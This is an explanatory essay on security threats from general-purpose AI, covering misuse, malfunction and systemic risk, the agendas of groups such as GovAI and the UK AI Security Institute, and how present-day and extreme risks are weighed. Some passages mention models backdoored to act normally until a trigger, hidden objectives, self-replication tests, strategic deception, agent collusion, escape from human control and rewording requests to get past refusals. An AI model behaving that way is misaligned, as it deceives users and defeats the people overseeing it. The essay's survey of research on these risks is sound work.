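# Security threats from general-purpose AI: present-day risks, extreme risks and how each is assessed

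## What general-purpose AI is and how it can threaten security

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do many different kinds of task. A single system can write code, summarise a scientific article, translate a contract and hold a conversation, whereas a narrow AI system does one task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The best-known examples of general-purpose AI are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, and the products that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. Most people use these systems for work, study and everyday questions, but some use them to commit fraud and attack computer networks. The systems also make mistakes, and because many organisations now depend on them, a fault in one model can have widespread effects.

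In this field, security means the safety of people, infrastructure, institutions and states from serious harm. It can also mean a computer system's resistance to interference. Both meanings apply when somebody steals an AI model or tampers with it. Unfair hiring decisions and copyright disputes do not count as security threats, though they may matter a great deal to those involved.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contains much of the shared vocabulary. Over 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, which is a limitation because the field changes from month to month.

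### Models, agents and safeguards

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. They set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units. Developers produce the weights through training. First, the model makes predictions, such as the next word of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the model makes mistakes. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, as in mathematics. The resulting model has many skills that nobody programmed individually.

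A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies can afford to build one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. However, its abilities can spread for less money through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. An assessment is therefore likely to become outdated if it assumes that only a handful of companies will ever have a given capability.

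An AI agent is a model with extra software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. It can browse the web, run programs, keep notes and act on what it finds, with little human oversight. For example, an agent can log in to a database and repair it, whereas a chatbot explains how. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the best agents succeeded half the time at software tasks that take a person about two and a half hours, and 80% of the time at tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes. These task lengths had been doubling roughly every seven months, so the figures date quickly. The gap between the two matters because an attacker who can try a hundred times may be content with a tool that works half the time, while a hospital needs a more reliable one.

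Companies often keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on a private machine and alter it. This has large benefits, since researchers can examine the model, speakers of small languages can adapt it, and a clinic can use it without sending patients' data to another company. It also means that the developer cannot enforce safeguards or withdraw the model, because copies remain on private disks even if a hosting site deletes its own. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, a capability that a company controls today may be free to download within about a year. Theft of the weights would have a similar effect immediately, although no case had been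 publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, and restrict who can use a model. None of these is reliable alone (users can still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request), so developers combine several. Restricted access has become more prominent in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners". The US government had requested the limit so that the model's capabilities could be assessed before its public launch on 9 July. The government had earlier told another developer, Anthropic, to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. The developer of an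 open-weight model can restrict access in this way only before release.

### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by the way in which harm comes about: through misuse, through malfunction, or through systemic effects.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI by a person, group or state to cause harm. The AI system works as its user intends. For example, a criminal might clone a company director's voice, phone the finance department and ask for an urgent transfer. Frauds of this type have taken millions of dollars from single victims.

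In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, a programmer might ask a model for the code of a login page and install it without noticing a flaw. Whoever finds the flaw can then get into customers' records, though nobody used AI with bad intent. Malfunctions also include loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Bengio and colleagues used a stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and judged that the systems they reviewed lacked the capabilities for loss of control in this sense. That judgement rests on evidence from before December 2025, and it does not rule out lesser failures, in which an agent oversteps its instructions but people manage to stop it.

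Systemic effects arise because many people and organisations use the same technology. A few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can affect all of them at once. Buying from several suppliers may help less than expected, because models from different developers appear to process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues also discuss the possibility that wide use could weaken oversight in critical sectors through automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. They call the larger societal effects highly speculative. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, the survey's chair, warns that office-holders might use AI to tighten their hold on power against opponents, a danger he thinks gets too little attention. The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean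 large-scale harm from the most capable models.

These routes can overlap. Someone might tamper with a model during its development so that it behaves normally until a certain condition arises. The tampering is misuse, but the company running the model would experience it as a malfunction, and if a whole sector relied on the model, the effect would be systemic. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives in experiments, but it is not known whether an outsider could do this to a commercial model in practice. The classification is still useful because the remedies differ. Refusals and account monitoring address misuse, but they would not have caught the flawed login page.

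### Why generality matters

A government can separate the dangerous version of many technologies from the harmless one, but this is hard with general-purpose AI because the same ability is often both useful and dangerous. People in the field call this "dual use".

Finding software flaws is the clearest case, because defenders do it to repair the flaws and attackers do it to break in. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA set up to make critical software safer, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, and some that they had not. That result does not depend on who runs the system. However, a defender then has to write a repair, test it and get it installed everywhere, while an attacker needs only one flaw that is still open. Defenders do have the advantage of being able to read their own source code, and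 Bengio and colleagues note that success at analysing source code does not reliably carry over to settings where the attacker cannot see it. They leave open which side gains more.

The same overlap limits what safeguards can do. A filter that blocks every question about software flaws also blocks the people whose job is to fix them. Some developers therefore reserve certain products for organisations they have vetted. This works only while no comparable model is available without vetting.

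A model can also develop capabilities that nobody aimed for, because training rewards good predictions and correct answers, and many skills help with those. Developers know from experience that using ten times as much computing power in training improves overall performance by a fairly predictable amount, but they cannot always foresee which skills the model will gain. Specialists call a skill an emergent capability if it arises unexpectedly during training and would have been hard to predict even with full knowledge of the training setup.

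Persuasion is a milder example of the problem. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and others, with almost 77,000 participants, which measured how far people's views on policy issues moved after conversations with various models. Each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with about 1.8 percentage points more persuasion. The effect is small, and it is a trend rather than a surprise, but it suggests that a company that pays for more computation to make a model better at programming also makes it slightly more persuasive.

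Some of a model's abilities are discovered only after release, so the list of what it can do is never quite complete when it is released. For example, outside testers have reportedly built additional software around certain models and drawn out greater cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

### Terms for assessing a threat

A threat model, or risk model, is a structured account of how a capability could lead to harm, and how likely and how large that harm would be. It names the people who might do the damage and what they would need besides AI, such as money, materials or skill. In computer security, the term more narrowly means a description of one target, such as a bank's payment server, along with the adversaries who might attack it, how they could do so and the defences in place. Both senses occur in writing on AI, sometimes within one document. Bengio and colleagues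 define threat modelling in their glossary as a search for vulnerabilities in an AI model or system, and elsewhere as a way to map how AI-related risks may materialise.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do, usually under controlled conditions. Results depend heavily on the test. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a 2025 cybersecurity competition for high-school students and solved none of the challenges in a professional one. A score can also be too high if the model saw the test questions during training, or too low if the testers fail to draw out its real ability.

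Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available tools. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given an AI model with a group given, for example, only the internet. If 30 of 100 beginners completed a laboratory exercise with the model and 20 of 100 without it, the uplift would be ten percentage points. A model can score very well in a capability evaluation and still give little uplift if the same answers are easy to find elsewhere or the hard part of the task is manual work.

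Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk that would exist without it. A model that gives real uplift may add almost no marginal risk if an equally capable one is already free to download. Developers of open-weight models have an obvious interest in this argument. Its weakness is that each new release looks harmless compared with the last one, even though a long series of small increases can raise the total risk a great deal. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point would show that rise.

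### A scale of harm

Estimates of risk combine the probability of an event with its severity. Severities in this field differ widely, so the table below compares losses ranging from an ordinary fraud to a $100 billion event. The last column gives the number of $10,000 frauds that would add up to the same loss.

| Loss from one event | An event of about this size | Equivalent number of $10,000 frauds |
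|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | A person sends savings to a caller who has cloned a relative's voice | 1 |
| $1 million | An executive transfers company money to an impostor | 100 |
| $100 million | An attack stops a large company's operations for weeks | 10,000 |
| $1 billion | An attack disrupts a major company together with its suppliers and customers | 100,000 |
| $10 billion | Damage spreads through thousands of organisations in several countries | 1 million |
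| $100 billion | Essential services fail across a large economy, with slow recovery | 10 million |

People have already used AI to commit frauds like those in the top two rows. The other rows illustrate scale and do not record AI-enabled attacks. Extreme risks, usually defined as thousands of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage, begin around the fifth row. An event in the bottom row would cause damage worth about three times the $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Deaths need a separate scale because an attack may kill many people but damage little property.

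The last column also shows that common crimes can add up to an extreme total. Ten million frauds would cost as much as one catastrophe, though the losses would fall on different people at different times, and banks and police could adapt along the way. Nobody knows the current total for AI-enabled fraud. Victims are often too embarrassed to report it, and Bengio and colleagues found that most of the evidence comes from collections of individual incidents, with little systematic measurement.

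## How research groups frame the threats

General-purpose AI can contribute to so many kinds of harm that research groups have to choose which to study. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London-based non-profit, calls security threats the central focus of its research. It studies both the risks that general-purpose systems pose now and the more extreme risks they could pose in the future. Other groups choose differently, and these choices affect which harms receive testing, funding and government attention.

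### From political questions to threat models

Allan Dafoe founded GovAI in 2018, when he taught the international politics of AI at the University of Oxford. GovAI succeeded a Yale group on the global politics of AI, started in 2016, and an Oxford programme started in 2017. It published its first research agenda in 2018 and credits that agenda with helping to define AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and international bodies can steer the technology. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls that the group was founded on the speculative premise that AI would transform the world within decades. At the time, the most impressive systems could beat people at Go but had little practical use.

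Most of GovAI's research still concerns institutions. It covers how developers can make responsible release decisions, how governments can regulate them, what international coordination can achieve and how access to computing power shapes the outcome. The right answers depend partly on how much harm a model could do, which is often unclear. Garfinkel notes, for instance, that experts still disagree about whether AI currently makes any form of terrorism meaningfully easier.

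In 2025 Luca Righetti started a threat modelling team at GovAI, which John Halstead now leads. One of the team's first products was a method for estimating risk from the results of biological capability tests. GovAI researchers also proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can see what a developer did. For 2026, GovAI planned to publish threat models of AI-enabled attacks on the electrical grid, cybercrime, new computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), and chemical and explosive attacks. It has already published some of this work in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* and *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*. GovAI's staff profile *Kamile Lukosiute* also lists a paper on the worldwide damage from cybercrime.

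These projects are much narrower than the questions about institutions. Each covers one kind of attack, so a specialist can dispute a particular step in the analysis, such as the assumed skill of the attackers or the cost of a blackout. But working attack by attack can miss harms that have no attacker or that come from several causes at once. GovAI's other plans for 2026 cover part of that gap. They include research on how states use AI, including for military purposes, on the automation of AI research, and on how society could better withstand harm from AI.

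GovAI advises governments and the companies they might regulate. Its researchers comment on the safety frameworks in which AI developers state what level of risk they will not accept. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI's donors in 2025 included the philanthropic funders Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. Its spending almost doubled that year to $11.9 million.

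### From a scenario to a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that dates from November 2023. It can test models before their release, which few outside groups can do. The government published the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). AISI says there that it weighs three things when it chooses what to study:

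- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI capabilities make the risk particularly worse
- whether a research organisation with government backing is best placed to deliver the solution

The test of advanced capabilities tends to exclude harms that older software can cause just as easily. The test of government backing favours problems on which a public body has an advantage, for example because it can work with the intelligence and defence agencies. AISI does not say how it weighs these considerations against each other, so two reasonable people could apply them and produce different lists. Its own list has six domains:

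- Cyber misuse is the use of AI to support or carry out malicious activity on computer systems.
- Dual-use science covers the misuse of systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks. The agenda does not go into the details of this work.
- Criminal misuse covers help with a range of other crimes.
- Autonomous systems covers AI that escapes control or takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
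- Societal resilience covers risks that emerge when many people and organisations use advanced AI, such as overreliance or instability in markets where AI agents trade with one another.
- Human influence covers AI that manipulates, persuades or deceives people.

AISI's method is clearest for cyber misuse. Its staff first work with the National Cyber Security Centre and other specialists to identify scenarios in which AI could do significant harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They next define the capabilities a model would need in each scenario and try to establish how expert a user must be to draw them out. They then build tests, and at the time of the agenda they had more than 80 automated ones, the hardest of which required roughly the skill of a cybersecurity professional. Automated tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, so experts also work with each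 model directly and measure the minimum human help it needs to finish a task.

The results inform mitigations. AISI compiles examples of requests that are harmful or harmless on balance, which help developers decide what a model should refuse. It also studies how to give defenders better access to strong models than attackers have.

Each step in this chain has a weakness. Failure on a test is reassuring only if the scenario depends on the tested capability and the testers drew out everything the model could do. A model that passes may still cause little harm, because an attacker also needs a motive, money and a vulnerable target. AISI planned to address part of this problem by measuring how much AI models improve less skilled people's performance on cyber tasks.

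The chain is less complete in other domains. For criminal misuse, AISI and its government partners wrote questions that asked for technical help with crimes, reworded them many times and put them to a variety of models. Another language model then graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The grades show how readily a model complies, but a substantial answer might not help a criminal. AISI notes that the tests covered only single text questions, although a real user can keep asking after a refusal.

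For autonomous systems, AISI borrows methods from the nuclear and aviation industries. One is fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. AISI similarly breaks a large capability into smaller ones that it can test separately. Its benchmark for self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, divides the capability into 50 tasks. AISI's work on societal resilience was new in 2025, and the team's first job was to find out how businesses and individuals were using AI. The threat in this area is still too loosely defined for a pass-or-fail test.

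The AI Security Institute (AISI) still had the same agenda on its website in June 2026. The agenda described realistic simulated networks as a future project, but by May 2026 AISI was already reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech on 12 October 2026 that AISI would help to develop ways of responding to and containing incidents caused by AI agents. That would take AISI beyond testing and advice. He also said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. A method that relies on testing the newest models therefore depends on decisions made in another country.

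### What counts as a threat

Almost every research group includes cyberattacks and biological weapons in its list of threats. The groups differ more over harms to individual users, nuclear and military matters, and how much attention to give AI systems that misbehave without a malicious user.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives harms to individuals a prominent place. It lists technical research priorities from a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The list includes cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and loss of control, but also child safety and mental health. Evidence of harm in these last two areas is already available. Incidents of people using AI to make sexual images without consent increased greatly over the previous year, and language models played a part in suicides,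 sometimes by confirming a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs. A chatbot may harm its own user, whereas AISI's cyber scenarios involve an attacker and a target.

Casper and Mindermann also changed how they organise the research. The 2025 edition covered risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after release. The new edition adds societal resilience, because the growth in incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Its intended readers are research funders, standards bodies and governments. It can help a government identify which safeguards need more research, but it makes no policy recommendations, including on whether to require those safeguards by law.

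Nuclear and military risks receive most attention in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the federation in 1945, and it still works mainly on weapons that could cause a global catastrophe. It held workshops on AI in biosecurity, cyber operations, nuclear risk and the military, which more than 300 people attended. Its advice is for policymakers, and it uses a formula familiar in national security:

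Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means the people or systems that might cause harm, along with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in software or institutions that let them succeed. Consequence means the resulting damage. Because the formula multiplies the three, moderate changes can combine into a large one. If AI raised each by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). A government can also reduce risk without stopping any attackers, for example by repairing software faster to lower vulnerability or preparing hospitals to limit the consequences.

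There are no agreed units for these quantities, however, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. It also assumes that the three are separate, which the federation acknowledges may not be true for very autonomous AI, because weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability that could turn the system itself into a threat.

The Federation of American Scientists also attributes the disagreement between groups to three different views of AI. On what it calls the "mirage" view, AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distracted policymakers. On the "normal technology" view, AI is powerful but manageable, like electricity, and most of the danger lies in how fallible institutions use it. On the "autonomous power" view, today's models may lead to systems that people cannot control. A person's view affects which evidence they look at. Someone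 who expects autonomous power will look at trends in models' test scores, whereas someone who sees a normal technology will look at what happened when a hospital or an army tried to use it.

The federation mostly works with the normal-technology and autonomous-power views because it thinks they make questions of global risk easiest to see. This is reasonable for a group concerned with catastrophe, but it leaves out critics who would regard the whole exercise as a distraction. The questions the federation suggests policymakers ask are more useful for testing any group's agenda. They include what evidence would challenge a claimed risk and whether that evidence would arrive in time to change course.

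Shanghai AI Laboratory gives the most weight to how AI systems themselves behave. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the laboratory's approach to seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. In February 2026, the researchers updated their assessment of five of these areas with tests on 13 models, including Chinese and American ones. They also tested remedies, including a training method that made models' opinions shift up to 62% less under persuasion.

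Tests like these are quick to repeat when a new model appears, but their results can be hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues say AI could increase cyber risk by helping a human attacker, which they call uplift, or by carrying out an attack itself. They estimate uplift from hacking puzzles that AI agents solve alone, so it is unclear how much a human attacker would gain. In the persuasion experiment, one language model tried to persuade another, and people may react differently.

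| Group | Threats included | Time horizon | Main method | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Mainly security threats, such as biological, chemical and cyber attacks; some work on jobs and the economy | Today's risks and more extreme future ones | Threat models, forecasts and policy analysis | AI companies; UK, US and EU policymakers |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber and criminal misuse, dual-use science, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Present and emerging risks | Tests of models, expert probing and studies with human participants | UK government, other governments and AI developers |
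| Casper and Mindermann | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, child abuse imagery, harm to mental health, unreliable agents, loss of control | Recent incidents, and severe attacks that may be possible within months or years | Review of research and consultation with over 100 contributors | Research funders, standards bodies and governments |
| Federation of American Scientists | AI in biology, cyber operations, nuclear stability and the military | Several possible futures instead of one forecast | Workshops with over 300 people and a general formula for risk | Policymakers and national security staff |
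| Liu and colleagues | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, collusion | Current models, as a warning of later ones | Tests of models and trials of remedies | AI developers and safety researchers |

The similarity of these lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups overlap, and shared members can spread oversights as well as good ideas. Contributors to the Singapore document included a GovAI researcher and a member of AISI's staff. Bowen Zhou of Shanghai AI Laboratory sat on the document's steering committee and co-wrote the laboratory's own assessment. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sat on the same committee, and his institute funded the federation's project.

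### What the security frame leaves out

AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that the two words differ in meaning. Safety covers harm in general, including an aircraft fault, whereas security usually implies an attacker. The centre feared that the new name reflected a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus".

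Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time, gave his reasons in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wanted the name to reflect serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also wanted AISI to consider future risks, including those from AI models that act without human direction. But AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was addressing through other programmes.

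Whether this was a change is disputed. When the government announced the new name, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that the institute had focused on security from the start, Fortune (2025) reported. However, The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Rishi Sunak's promise as prime minister in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Hogarth may be right about where the staff spent most of their time, but the government had promised broader work.

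Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told The Independent that the narrower scope could leave a range of harms unaddressed. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, worried about who would decide what data goes into AI models. He said that if the government stopped examining this, it would in effect hand the decision to the largest internet companies.

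The agenda that followed three months later was broader than these critics had reason to expect, and included emotional dependence on chatbots and the threat to economic stability from changes in the labour market. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. But bias did not return as a research domain, and the security frame affects what researchers ask about the remaining subjects. Researchers studying economic stability might find no problem if total employment stays steady, even if thousands of people in one occupation lose their careers. A security researcher will tend to ask whether an attacker could steal personal data from a model, while a privacy researcher will tend to ask whether the company should have collected it.

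Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects on different grounds. She welcomed the prospect that AISI might examine AI in defence. She thinks it poses serious risks there because frontier models have security flaws and adversaries could extract sensitive data from them. But she feared that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" would lead to approval of these systems before they were ready, so she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. AISI, by contrast, describes itself as an independent technical partner to AI companies. The partnership gives it early access to models, which makes its tests more useful, but also gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Khlaaf offers no evidence that this has softened any result.

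The best argument for the security frame is that some work will not happen unless a public institute does it. A university cannot easily test an unreleased model against secret intelligence about attackers, and a company has little incentive to publicise the worst thing its product can do. Courts, regulators, journalists and others can already investigate a biased hiring system, so on this argument a small public institute should focus on the work that only it can do.

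Besides security, GovAI supports research on unemployment, inequality, privacy and unaccountable decisions by companies, and it believes that the governance solutions to many of AI's risks are "intertwined". It does not argue this at length, but some proposals are good examples. Its researchers have suggested ways to link AI agents to their users, which could help police trace a fraudster or help a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing. Casper and Mindermann likewise found that shared incident reporting and secure access for outside evaluators would help in every area they considered, from cyberattacks to mental health. GovAI also does substantial work on employment, and estimated that language models could directly affect an average of 17% of the tasks of a US company's workforce, or 47% if partly integrated into the software that employees use.

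The reply is much less convincing for discrimination. An investigator checking whether a bank's AI system treats applicants unfairly needs the bank's decisions and information about the people it rejected. Testing whether the underlying model can help build a weapon provides neither. Restricting access to frontier models would not help much, since a simple scoring program can discriminate too. GovAI's main workstreams for 2025 included one on economics but none on discrimination or privacy, so its researchers were not doing this work. Kyle named two programmes that would address bias instead of AISI: a competition that supports new technical and social remedies, and work on assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly. He did not describe either as independent testing like AISI's work on security.

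## What separates a present-day risk from an extreme one

A present-day risk comes from capabilities now in use and has already caused some harm. An extreme risk involves thousands of deaths or tens of billions of dollars in damage, whenever it might occur, though laws and company policies set their own thresholds. A single risk can be both, because "present-day" describes timing and evidence while "extreme" describes size. For example, criminals already use AI in ordinary cyberattacks, and the same models might make a much larger attack possible.

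### Five questions in one label

Researchers have often divided their field into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, pointed out that these labels run several questions together. They separated four, each of which is a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: does the harm come from AI that exists now or from much more advanced AI?
- Impacts: does the harm fall soon or far in the future?
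- Certainty: how well do people understand the harm, and how speculative is it?
- Extremity: how large is the harm?

A fifth question is whether anyone could reverse the harm. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention irreversible consequences but do not treat them as a separate dimension. Reversibility needs its own dimension because it does not follow from the size of the harm. A large economy can recover from a $10 billion loss, but a developer that releases an open-weight model can never take it back, even if the model turns out to do little harm.

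Some definitions use dates to define near-term issues but AI capabilities to define long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a career guide that defined near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. An injustice that today's software causes and that lasts for fifty years has no clear place in this scheme.

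The confusion has also led people to misunderstand what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem in advance.

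The table applies the five questions to some simple cases.

| Case | Does the capability exist? | When would the harm fall? | How certain is it? | How large is it? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal clones a relative's voice and steals $10,000 | Yes | Now | Well documented | Small | Partly, if a bank refunds the money |
| An attacker uses an existing model to shut down essential services across a country | Possibly | At any time | Uncertain | Extreme | The damage to property is, but the deaths are not |
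| Scoring software shuts some families out of credit and jobs for generations | Yes | Over decades | Partly understood | Large in total | With difficulty |
| A household robot of the future breaks the crockery | No | Later | Easy to foresee | Small | Yes |
| A future AI system permanently escapes human control | Probably not | Later | Very uncertain | Extreme | No |

The usual labels fit the attack on essential services worst. If a model already on sale could help someone carry it out, the harm could happen tomorrow, yet nobody has seen such an attack and the damage would be extreme. Someone who labels it "long-term" may postpone work that is already urgent. The same point applies to even larger harms. A central theme of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) is that AI need not match human intelligence to threaten humanity's existence.

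These questions are not fully independent, because studying the largest harms usually requires more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension may be the main source of division in the field. Some researchers choose well-understood problems because they doubt that anyone can do useful work on the others. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Others choose the problems with the highest stakes and accept poor evidence. In 2020 Prunkl and Whittlestone judged that GovAI's work mostly concerned long-term impacts but covered the whole range of AI capabilities, from current to advanced.

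### Equal expected costs, unequal evidence

One way to compare a common harm with a rare one is by expected cost, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives the example of a medical chatbot. If it has a 1% chance of giving wrong advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. (This assumes that every error leads to a claim.)

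Expected cost lets us compare frequent, smaller harms with rare catastrophes, but it can hide the difference between them. Suppose AI-enabled crime causes a thousand incidents a year at $1 million each, for a total of $1 billion. Suppose also that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe costing $100 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is 0.01 × $100 billion, which is also $1 billion a year.

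Over ten years, the incidents will cost about $10 billion. The catastrophe has the same expected cost, but because its chance of happening is 1% per year, there is about a 90% chance (0.99^10) that it won't happen in that time and will cost nothing. If it does happen, the loss is at least $100 billion. A government that relied only on experience would therefore most likely conclude after a decade that the incidents were the whole problem.

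The quiet decade would be weak evidence for that conclusion. To see how weak, let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe and ask how high *p* could be if ten quiet years still had a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without a catastrophe thus rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%. The next table shows the chance of ten years without one, and the expected cost, for several yearly probabilities.

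| Yearly chance of a $100 billion event | Chance of ten quiet years | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | $100 million |
| 1% | 90% | $1 billion |
| 5% | 60% | $5 billion |
| 10% | 35% | $10 billion |
| 26% | 5% | $26 billion |

A decade without an incident would be unsurprising in most of these rows, though their expected costs differ by a factor of 260. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take almost 300 years without an incident.

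Records are much more useful for common incidents than for catastrophes. If common incidents happen independently, the yearly total will usually fall within about 6% of its long-run average, so one year of good records is enough for a fair estimate. If the rate doubled, investigators would notice within weeks. But if the yearly chance of catastrophe doubled from 1% to 2%, the chance of a quiet decade would fall only from 90% to 82%. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would favour the lower one by 53% to 47% after a quiet decade. A bank can therefore use incident records to check whether a new safeguard has reduced fraud, but nobody can use them to check whether a new rule has halved the chance of a catastrophe.

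Real records are less complete than this, since many victims of fraud never report it. The calculation also assumes that the yearly probability stays constant, but AI models change so fast that a quiet year with an older model is weak evidence about a newer one. Incident records do offer some evidence about extreme risks when small and large attacks share steps. If criminals often get into hospital networks, for example, access is not the main obstacle to a larger attack. But nobody can tell from a count of break-ins whether anyone could disable hundreds of hospitals at once, or would want to.

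The 1% in the example was an assumption. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a real AI catastrophe much more reliably. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a sound estimate needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

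Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it was not, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects events that have not happened yet, so more observation would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if, as with the asteroid, the true risk may be zero and research could establish this. They include catastrophe caused by an AI system acting against its developer's intent.

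Their criticism is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but governments still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A government that spends nothing on a possible catastrophe is acting as if the probability were very low, and it has no better evidence for that than others have for an estimate of 1%.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present ones

The argument over priorities grew sharper in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to turn from hypothetical disasters to the harm AI was already doing, and said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Critics complained mainly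 that speculation about the future drew attention away from biased decisions and other demonstrated harms, and that this suited technology companies.

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why people should not care about both present-day and extreme risks, and the connections between them. This is a fair question for individuals, but a research funder has a fixed budget and cannot pay for everything it cares about.

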